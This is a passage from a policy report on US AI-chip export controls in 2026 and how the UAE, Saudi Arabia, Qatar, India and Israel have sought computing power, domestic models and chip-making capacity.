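State-owned companies and government contractors are not exempt, but they can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days. The Commerce Department also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. According to *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the international law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rule mostly gives the UAE wider use of existing exceptions to the licensing system. Many newspapers wrongly described the change as making chips licence-free for the UAE.

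G42 and Core42 are exempt until 6 April 2027 and will keep the exemption automatically only if they become American companies by then. The rule does not define what that means, but The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Emirati officials plan to make G42 a US company with mainly American owners. If the conversion fails, the two companies can still apply for approval, and Washington will have another chance to set conditions.

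This arrangement changes what the UAE is getting, because G42 was supposed to give the country computing power of its own. If American investors come to own most of G42, the government agencies will be the only Emirati bodies left on the list. Sheikh Tahnoon might still influence the company through a minority stake or a management contract, but American courts and regulators would have much more power over it than they do now.

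The security terms mainly exclude Chinese companies. These companies still need a licence to receive advanced chips in the UAE, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that a place on the approved list does not override this requirement. It adds that exporters need a licence if they know a buyer will train models for Chinese military-intelligence or weapons purposes. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power also applies in the UAE.

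Critics doubt that these terms are enough. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports fears that G42 will rent its new computing power to Beijing. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove it could keep a data centre secure. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that G42's earlier licences had caused arguments within the administration, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers, and that the new rule ends the debate. Officials could previously reconsider G42 with each application, but they will now see its purchases mainly through the reports it files and the Commerce Department's export control officer in the UAE.

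### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. The Commerce Department's reasons for the July rule include the UAE's support for that campaign, Operation Epic Fury, and Emirati investment in the United States, which the department values at more than $1 trillion. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war started. They cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner of the United States in 2016.

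The war also exposed the campus to attack, and Iran had publicly named it as a target. In September 2026, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW project because of the conflict (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, describes the new design as several smaller, hardened sites instead of a single campus of ten square miles.

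Splitting the campus limits what one missile can destroy, but each extra site needs its own power connection, cooling and guards. ORF Middle East (2026), a research institute, expects the next phase of Gulf construction to divert significant spending into physical and cyber defence, and notes that war-risk insurance for Gulf shipping has become several times more expensive. It also found that roughly $300 billion in investment pledges remained in place as of mid-2026. In *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026), Ruth Berry of Nvidia said the company remained committed to the region. Nvidia has chips to sell there, so its statement is weaker evidence than the on-time completion of the first two buildings, which G42's partners had promised by the end of the year.

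### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia started later. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 to combine the kingdom's scattered AI projects in one company under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the main state investment fund. Google already had an agreement with the PIF to build AI capacity in the kingdom. Humain has since added Nvidia, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft and xAI as partners. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) describes the company's preparations to sell shares to the public, with no date fixed.

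The Saudi deal resembles the Emirati one. The two countries signed a Strategic AI Partnership during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November 2025. Carrington, in *US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news*, describes it as tying easier export conditions to new Saudi investment. The Commerce Department authorised 35,000 GB300s for Humain the same week. Hours earlier, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the licence covered about 6 per cent of the planned purchase.

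Washington asked for a detailed say in how Humain would use the chips. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reports that Riyadh gave American officials an operational plan for deploying them at Humain's sites. The agreement limits the chips to uses that both sides approve in advance, and the talks also covered American oversight inside Saudi installations. A private cloud company would rarely accept such terms from a supplier, but Humain did because Saudi Arabia was still in a group of countries for which each sale required a licence. It remains in that group in December 2026.

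Construction is under way, but on a much smaller scale than announced. In August 2026 Humain said that AMD processors were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced a further 84 MW with Nvidia, or about 27,000 chips. The schedule is Blackwell chips from the last quarter of 2026 and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 MW. Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also plan a 500 MW data centre.

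Humain's borrowing suggests that it expects electricity supply to be the next delay. In November 2026 the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks the sum down into $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 MW, and $373 million for substations and power lines that could eventually supply 1 GW. If the American licences for the other 975 MW never come, Humain will have a grid connection far larger than its chips need.

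### Qatar

Qatar has followed a similar path through Qai, an AI company owned by its sovereign fund. iFynx's *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) reports that the country can import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, with 100,000 for Qai and 200,000 for American-managed data centres. These numbers are provisional because they come from a software company's blog and, according to the article, Washington has not published parts of the arrangement. But the split is close to those elsewhere in the Gulf, where American companies also get the larger share of capacity.

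| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced plans | 5 GW campus; reported draft of 500,000 chips a year | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 (unconfirmed) |
| Licence for the national company, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Up to 35,000 GB300s | None announced |
| Progress by December 2026 | Buildings for 200 MW complete | AMD systems running; 84 MW Nvidia expansion starting | No figures |
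| Share for American companies | Four-fifths in the reported draft | 50 of the 84 MW in the latest expansion | Two-thirds (unconfirmed) |
| Ordinary local buyers | Need a licence | Need a licence | Need a licence |

### What the sovereign funds have bought

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The Gulf funds invest oil and gas income, and their governments can direct them towards political goals as well as profit. Abu Dhabi has been the most active in using its funds to invest in AI. Mubadala, a fund with about $327 billion in assets, and G42 founded MGX in 2024 to invest only in AI and related technology, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it. By mid-2026 MGX had raised $49 billion through an AI fund, and it aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

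MGX owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and helped finance Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain put $3 billion into xAI early in 2026. The largest commitment in Europe is a campus near Paris that MGX is developing with Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

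None of these stakes is known to carry a right to use the companies' models. American law discourages such terms. A government committee reviews foreign investments for security risks, and it can review even small stakes in sensitive technology companies if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important technical decisions or access to technical secrets. Foreign funds that want to avoid a review usually buy passive shares, which the companies also prefer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a July 2025 memo, which *Wired* published, that the company would seek Gulf money while continuing to oppose large training clusters in the region.

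The Gulf funds' shares in Anthropic and OpenAI did not secure their governments access to the companies' restricted models in June 2026, though the shares could still rise in value because of those models. Lutnick's order made no exception for Anthropic's foreign investors, and OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to companies based in the United States, although MGX was one of its shareholders.

The investments have been more useful in attracting data centres and customers. A developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power has a reason to locate some of it where its investors have cheap energy, as OpenAI did in Abu Dhabi and xAI plans to do in Saudi Arabia. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed several agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies in the autumn of 2026,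 while funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Such contracts make a sudden withdrawal more expensive for OpenAI, but they do not bind the American government, which imposed the controls in June.

### Gulf models and Chinese technology

The UAE was early to build open-weight models, which no foreign supplier can withdraw. In September 2023, its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then the largest open-weight model available, and reported that it performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

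The number of operations needed to train a model of this kind is about six times its number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training text. Falcon 180B has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion fragments, so training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for closed models was about 26 times higher, but no model had reached it even by January 2025, so Falcon was a serious effort for its time. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon.

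Since then the institute has concentrated on small models that are cheap to run. The largest version of Falcon-H1, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters, and the institute reported that it matched models twice its size. The leading open-weight models have meanwhile grown to about a trillion parameters. ORF Middle East notes that Chinese developers lead the open-weight market and describes national efforts across the developing world, including those in the Gulf, as below the frontier. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, which runs Humain's chatbot, specialises in Arabic. Falcon and ALLaM can answer citizens' questions or process documents on a government's own machines, but neither could have replaced Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities.

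Some Emirati work has relied on Chinese models. In September 2025 Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. They built it by further training Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university has since moved to a base model of its own. G42 had a practical reason to want strong open-weight models that did not come from China, and in July 2026, a month after the suspension, it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia had started. "Frontier open models are essential," said G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

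Chinese suppliers also remain in the region's commercial market. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and Alibaba sells cloud services in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture with the telecommunications company stc. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, said in 2025 that it was running a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its Dammam data centre. Aramco also has a 49 per cent stake in Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies. In the UAE, Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025.

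The American security terms allow Gulf states to use Chinese suppliers because the terms apply only to particular companies and chips. G42 had to remove its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips, but a Saudi retailer can rent Huawei servers without US approval. The licence requirement does, however, limit what Chinese cloud companies can offer in the Gulf, since they cannot freely install advanced American chips there. The Gulf states have therefore kept Chinese suppliers for ordinary cloud services and some models, while relying on American chips for their largest projects.

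### Whether money bought a higher tier

The main evidence that it did comes from the UAE. In 2023 the country needed a licence for every advanced chip. Freifeld reports that its government and leading AI company now need none, and that it is the only member of its export-control group outside the international export-control regimes. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman places the 2025 licences within a broader American policy of "compute diplomacy". *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) dates the policy's consolidation to Trump's visit in May 2025.

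Saudi Arabia's experience suggests that money was not enough. The crown prince promised to invest $600 billion in the United States in May 2025 and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November. On his visit to Washington that month, he secured a deal for F-35 fighter jets, a civil nuclear agreement and major non-NATO ally status, according to AFP's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales* (2025). Yet the Saudi AI firm Humain still needs licences. The most visible difference between Saudi Arabia and the UAE in July 2026 was the UAE's part in the war.

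Some American politicians suspect that the Trump family's business interests also influenced the chip decision. Senator Elizabeth Warren says the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the decision "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. With only two countries to compare, nobody outside the negotiations can say how much each consideration mattered.

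The new status is also less exceptional than it sounds. When the UAE and Saudi Arabia won approval for GB300s in 2025, buyers in India, Brazil and Malaysia needed no approval to import the same chips. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* presents the two Gulf states as the only countries outside Tier 1 to win approval that year, but Washington was not enforcing the tiers by then. Most Indian companies can still buy the chips freely, while Emirati companies not on the approved list have to apply. The Gulf states started from a worse position than those countries, and much of their spending went on catching up.

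The Gulf states' access to chips could still change. In *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), Soliman says the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and would survive the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026. Winter-Levy expects Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check more carefully how Gulf customers use its chips. Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative John Moolenaar are trying to pass tighter chip controls this year, and Moolenaar wants them in the annual defence bill. G42's exemption expires four months after Nagraj reported the first buildings complete, with 96 per cent of the planned campus still to build.

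## India: public computing, home-built models and a domestic chip programme

Unlike companies in the Gulf states, Indian companies could import advanced AI chips without a licence until January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule put India in Tier 2. The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry body, warned that Indian companies might have to delay or shrink planned data centres with several hundred thousand chips, which would help their global competitors. In February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a joint plan for large AI infrastructure in India using American equipment, including the obstacles to building it.

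The cap would hardly have affected the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that subsidises computing for researchers and start-ups. Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, put the Mission's stock at just over 38,000 chips in June 2026. The national cap for 2025 to 2027 was about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Private suppliers own the Mission's chips, and each could also have imported 1,700 H100s a year outside the cap, or 23,800 a year for 14 suppliers. In principle, the Mission could therefore have reached its present size without using the national cap.

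Private plans were much larger. At 3 kilowatts per chip, as in the Saudi project described earlier, a 1-gigawatt data centre holds about 330,000 chips, more than six times the cap. Reliance Industries, one of India's largest companies, is planning on that scale at Jamnagar in Gujarat. It could have applied to become a validated end user, with an allowance of 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, but only if India first made a security arrangement with the United States. India has avoided formal alliances since independence, so it might have found that condition harder to accept than the limit on chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule before India had to decide.

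### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. ORF Middle East gives this as $1.25 billion, but at the July 2026 exchange rate it is worth about $1.08 billion. The difference matters because Nvidia prices its chips in dollars.

The government subsidises the use of chips and leaves most of the buying to others. Companies bid to supply computing time at agreed prices, and approved users get a 40 per cent discount. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 winning bidders, whose processors come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. The suppliers can also sell to commercial customers, which protects them if subsidised demand is weak. This arrangement spreads the 38,000 chips across many companies' data centres, so no single project can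 use them all for one training run.

In August 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). A GPU hour is one chip used for one hour, so the total equals about ten days of continuous use for each of 38,000 chips. It may leave out the largest model developers, since the government reported its support for them separately. Even so, it suggests that smaller users have needed only a small part of what the suppliers installed.

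About 20 start-ups have used the discount, according to Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of the Bengaluru company Sarvam. The Mission has also run 11 national hackathons and innovation challenges, and public institutions now use 20 of the resulting products.

Two other machines will add to the supply. The government has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations a second, for its own data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, the system has about as much computing power as 1,100 H100s. G42 of Abu Dhabi and the American chip company Cerebras have agreed to build one of 8 exaflops. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) explains that the Emiratis will pay for this machine, its chips will be American, and Indian law will require the data to stay in India.

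All of this is modest by international standards. The licence G42 received in November 2025 covered chips equivalent to about 88,000 H100s, more than twice the Mission's total even if every one of its chips were as fast as an H100.

### Models built with public support

The Mission has selected 20 proposals for new models. Twelve are for large models that handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property.

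| Developer | Output so far |
|---|---|
| Sarvam | Language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters; Indus, a chat application |
| BharatGen, a university-led consortium | Multilingual models |
| Gnani.AI | A model that takes speech and replies in speech |
| Avataar AI | A video generator |

Sarvam trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch on subsidised chips, unlike the Emirati developers of the first K2 Think, who started from a Chinese model. In *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, Dhruvaraj (2026) says the company's strategy is to sell local training and hosting as part of the product. Its intended customers are Indian businesses and public bodies that need AI that works in Indian languages, often by voice.

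The government told parliament how many parameters these models have but gave no test scores, so its account does not show how they compare with foreign ones. The leading open-weight models have about ten times as many parameters as Sarvam's largest, but models of the same size can perform very differently, so parameter counts are a poor substitute for test scores.

Sarvam is working on a trillion-parameter model with continued support from the Mission, which has enough chips to train it. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in 2025, on 15.5 trillion word fragments, and the model uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each fragment. The first and longest stage of training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion). A cluster of 4,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its rated speed could do that in about three weeks.

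Developers also need computing power for experiments, failed runs and the later training that teaches a model to reason and use software. They need good data and people who have trained large models, few of whom work in India. If Sarvam copies a design like Kimi K2's, it may produce a competent model about two years after Moonshot did, but catching up with the models that Washington restricted in June 2026 would take far more.

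### What a domestic AI chip requires

Every model in the table runs on foreign chips. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia supplies the main projects of Reliance, the data-centre operator Yotta, the engineering company Larsen & Toubro and Sarvam. India's semiconductor programme is meant to reduce this dependence, although most of it has little to do with AI.

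The first phase of the India Semiconductor Mission had a budget of 760 billion rupees. On 15 July 2026 the cabinet approved a second phase, Semicon 2.0, with a budget of 1.275 trillion rupees ($13.23 billion), according to w.media's *India approves US$ 13.23 billion for Semicon 2.0 scheme* (2026). The aim is to meet 75 per cent of domestic chip demand by 2030, according to IANS' *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). Most of that demand is for chips in cars, phones, appliances and industrial equipment, so India could reach the target without making any AI chips.

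Many of the world's chip engineers work in India, mostly for foreign companies. Indian institutions have designed the general processors SHAKTI and VEGA, which the government wants to commercialise. An AI server needs a general processor to run its operating system and manage its work, but training a large model on general processors would be too expensive.

India's work on its own GPU is at a much earlier stage. Rediff's *IIT Delhi Breakthrough* (2026) reports that researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi have designed the country's first working "micro-GPU", whose uses include embedded devices. A processor for training large models is thousands of times more powerful than a micro-GPU and must exchange data with thousands of other processors.

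In November 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, set a target of about 24 months for an Indian GPU, or late 2028. "This will not happen overnight," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years*. Two days later the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said officials were still finalising the roadmap. Neither has said how fast the chip should be, so a modest processor for running small models would meet the target.

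**Fabrication.** Tata Electronics is building India's first commercial chip factory at Dholera in Gujarat, with technology from the Taiwanese manufacturer Powerchip and help from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Vaishnaw expects the first wafer in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). The plant should eventually produce 50,000 wafers, the silicon discs that chips are printed on, a month.

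The Dholera plant will make chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into the same area. Manufacturers first produced 28-nanometre chips in volume around 2011, and the chips are still useful for cars and household electronics. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre chip had 8 billion transistors, while its H100, which TSMC makes with a process from its 5-nanometre family, has 80 billion.

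An Indian GPU good enough to train large models would therefore have to be made abroad, probably by TSMC or Samsung. Both use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule would let the US restrict exports of the chip to India, even if an Indian company rather than Nvidia designed it. The US does not currently require a licence for such exports.

**High-bandwidth memory.** A processor can multiply numbers only as fast as memory can deliver them. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of connections. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it. Supplies are short even for established buyers because strikes on Qatar disrupted production of the helium that chip factories use for cooling. ORF Middle East expects shortages to last into 2027.

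India makes none of this memory. The American company Micron has a plant at Sanand in Gujarat that packages and tests memory chips from its factories abroad. Prokerala's *Centre approves 'Semicon 2.0' with Rs 1,27,500 crore outlay* (2026) breaks down the twelve approved manufacturing projects:

- one silicon factory, at Dholera;
- one factory for silicon carbide chips, which control high-voltage electricity;
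- one factory for tiny gallium nitride display lights;
- nine packaging plants.

None of them would make memory chips.

India has made the most progress in chip packaging. Packaging plants cut finished chips from the wafer, add external electrical connections and seal them in a case. The work needs less capital than fabrication. Five of the twelve projects had begun commercial production by November 2026, according to Prokerala's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026), up from three in July.

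AI chips need advanced packaging, a more difficult process that joins the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of it, and its limited capacity has repeatedly held back Nvidia's output. India has approved one relevant project, a plant in Odisha for the American company 3D Glass Solutions, which makes packaging bases from glass. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves semiconductor manufacturing units in ODISHA, PUNJAB and ANDHRA PRADESH* presents it as the country's move into advanced packaging. The four plants in that announcement have a combined budget of 46 billion rupees, or less than $500 million.

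Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, the software Nvidia has built since 2007 to control its chips. A new chip needs its own version of those tools, or developers must rewrite and retest their work. AMD spent years on this problem even though its chips were nearly as fast as Nvidia's. Krishnan's plan includes an Indian software ecosystem, but India Semiconductor Mission's *Semicon 2.0* doesn't list software among the scheme's fields, which are design, equipment, materials, manufacturing, packaging, research and talent.

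| Step | What India had in late 2026 | What it has funded or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Design | General processors and a university micro-GPU | A national GPU by about late 2028; 24 design projects by small companies |
| Fabrication | No commercial silicon factory in operation | Dholera, first wafer likely in 2028, older generations only |
| High-bandwidth memory | None | No memory factory among the twelve projects |
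| Packaging | Several ordinary plants in production | Nine plants in all, one of them for advanced glass packaging |
| Software | Reliance on Nvidia's tools | Part of the GPU plan, with no published date |

Indian companies and the state-run Centre for Development of Advanced Computing also build servers, which officials often mention alongside the chip programme. Building them locally keeps some of the spending in India, but servers with Nvidia chips are still subject to American export controls.

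### After the June 2026 suspension

India gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in late May 2026, according to ORF Middle East. About two weeks later, the US government cut foreigners off from Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, and from Fable 5. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that India was Anthropic's second-largest market. It was also OpenAI's second-largest, with about 100 million ChatGPT users.

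India's IT services firms, led by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), had the most at stake. They write and maintain software for foreign clients, and programming is one of the tasks that AI models do best, so a firm without the best model will struggle to match its competitors' prices. Under the June order, an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa counted as a foreign person even in a client's office in New Jersey. Because Anthropic shut Fable 5 down for everyone, TCS never had to compete with American firms that still had it. If a developer could check its users' nationality, the same order would immediately put Indian firms at a disadvantage. Something closer to this happened with GPT-5.6, which for twelve days was available only to about 20 companies based in the United States.

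Within two days of the order, some proposed a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, about 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget. Others called for Indian companies to adopt open-weight models, including Chinese ones, a step that would cost much less and could begin immediately.

The government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy. Kumar, citing *The Economic Times*, reported that officials would use the think tank's recommendations to expand the IndiaAI Mission or start a new programme, and that they wanted more data centres to keep AI processing in the country. In July Vaishnaw said that India would add computing capacity, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

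The decisions since then have mostly continued existing policy. The largest is Semicon 2.0, a second phase that the government had already announced in its February budget, four months before the suspension. The government has also kept supporting Sarvam's trillion-parameter model and set the date for a national GPU. It has apparently not adopted the $5 billion fund. The suspension lasted only eighteen days, which probably made it easier to put off a commitment of that size.

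France was also interested in working with India. Two days after the order, Kapoor (2026) reported in *National Security vs AI Access* that President Emmanuel Macron had said the two countries were exploring deeper cooperation on AI. France has Mistral, a developer that publishes the weights of many of its models, and India has a large market and many engineers. A partnership could give both countries a supplier outside the United States and China, but Mistral trains its models on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

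### Chinese models on American chips

India has been more hostile to Chinese technology companies than the Gulf states have. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash, screens Chinese investment, and keeps Huawei out of its 5G networks. Chinese open-weight models are an exception, because an Indian company can run one without sending data to the developer or buying anything from it.

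In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs open-weight models for customers on servers in India, including models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The launch caused an online backlash (Deccan Chronicle, *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash*, 2026) because Sarvam had become the best-known symbol of Indian AI independence. In the same week, Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned against relying on foreign models (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

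Pratyush Kumar answered that Sarvam ran the Chinese models on chips it had bought privately and used the subsidised chips for its own model. Krishnan accepted this account. He said in Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) that AI companies need revenue, and that government departments also use open-weight models because this keeps their data in the country.

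The defence is right about withdrawal and data. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that is already on a server in Mumbai, and the operator can prevent the model from sending anything abroad. But the model may repeat Chinese censorship or write insecure code in ways that are hard to detect. The Chinese developers could also stop publishing their weights, leaving Indian users with models that gradually fall behind.

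The American rule of November 2026 does not appear to prevent this arrangement, because Token Factory's Indian customers can use a Chinese model without any Chinese company receiving computing power. The Mission's suppliers need to be more careful when seeking customers abroad, because a supplier that rents more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese-owned companies could need an American licence for its chips.

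India is meanwhile encouraging American companies to build there. Google announced a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in the country two months later. The February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. India has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains. These investments bring jobs and computing capacity and give American companies a reason to lobby against new restrictions on India, but, as in the Gulf, they do not give the government control of the chips.

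### Self-reliance or applications

Raghavan's argument for self-reliance is partly economic. According to Pratyush Kumar, Indians use several trillion tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) every day, most of them from abroad. If AI takes over much of the work that Indian offices now export, spending on imported tokens will rise while export income falls. The argument is also cultural, since American developers have less reason than Indian ones to perfect a voice assistant for a farmer who speaks Maithili.

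Vaishnaw has put more emphasis on use. According to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, he wants the country to lead the world in applying AI and named agriculture, health and education as the main fields. India has the programmers to build applications, which need far less capital than frontier models. Joshi reaches a similar conclusion for middle powers in general. She considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most of them and recommends "managed interdependence", in which a state accepts foreign suppliers but avoids depending entirely on any of them.

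India's number of users gives it some bargaining power, but less than one might expect from that number alone. Revenue per user is still higher in North America and Europe, according to ORF Middle East. And the June order came from the US government, which loses nothing directly when Anthropic's Indian customers leave.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?* that the government has picked a few companies to support without building the wider industry those companies need, and that Sarvam turned to Chinese models as a result. The unequal use of the Mission's computing fits this criticism, though weak demand from smaller companies could also explain it.

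If applications can switch models quickly, such as a hospital's software moving from Claude to an open-weight model in a day, India can buy the best foreign model while it is available and keep a weaker one on Indian servers for emergencies. This backup would cost a small fraction of $5 billion a year, and Token Factory already provides much of what it needs. It would be good enough for translation, customer service and most office tasks, but not for finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do, because a weaker model may miss the flaws that matter.

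Training models at home still has some value under this approach, even if the models are never among the best. Engineers who have trained a large model are better able to inspect a Chinese one, adapt it to Indian languages and keep developing the last published version if new releases stop. The domestic GPU is harder to justify as protection against a cut-off, because for at least the next several years it would depend on foreign factories and memory that the US government can also restrict.

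## Israel: an ally seeking to return to unrestricted access

Israel, like India, could import advanced AI chips without a licence until the AI Diffusion Rule put it in Tier 2, outside the list of 18 allies with unlimited access. That rule came fifteen months after the 2023 licence requirement. Israel is in export group D:4 because of concerns about missile technology, and was exempt from the 2023 requirement only because it is also in A:6. ArentFox Schiff's *NOT Letting The Chips Fall Where They May* (2023), a law firm's guide to the 2023 rule, names only two countries that were exempt for this reason, Israel and Cyprus.

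The two countries' armed forces work closely together, and the United States gives Israel $3.8 billion a year in military aid. In July 2022 the two governments started a high-level dialogue on technology, with subjects including AI and "trusted technology ecosystems", according to the White House's *Joint U.S.-Israel Statement on Launching Strategic High-Level Dialogue on Technology* (2022). The Jewish Press (2025) pointed out that some of the companies whose chips the rule restricted develop them in Israel. Eitan Yudilevich wrote on a Times of Israel blog that he was surprised the rule did not place Israel among the closest allies.

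Israeli industry reacted with alarm. *Israel faces AI crisis under new US export regulations*, published by CTech the day the rule came out, quoted people in the local market as saying that every AI processor would need separate American approval and that start-ups might find it almost impossible to operate. These predictions were too pessimistic, because one buyer could import 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The rule also exempted shipments to companies that develop chips, which should have protected Nvidia's Israeli design teams. The cap mattered more for the large data centres that Israel hoped to attract.

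### Why Israel was not in the top tier

American officials gave only general reasons for the tiers, chiefly that they wanted to keep the most capable systems among close allies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that a government could get a larger cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy policies and technology security with American ones. Neither explains why Israel was in a lower tier than Ireland and New Zealand.

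Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* gives a more specific reason, which is that the middle-tier countries did not regulate exports to China and allowed Chinese investment in critical infrastructure. This is a newspaper's interpretation, and it fits Israel better than some of the other countries. A Chinese state-owned company has run a container terminal in Haifa since 2021, despite American objections. But Poland and Switzerland, which Globes puts in the same group, do control exports of sensitive technology. Germany was in Tier 1 even though it had let the Chinese shipping company COSCO buy almost a quarter of a terminal in Hamburg.

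Membership of export-control agreements may also explain Israel's place in Tier 2, though no official has confirmed this. Every Tier 1 country except Taiwan belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exports of arms and of civilian technology with military uses. Israel follows the arrangement's control lists but is not a member. But Poland and Portugal are members, and they were also in Tier 2.

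### The end of the rule

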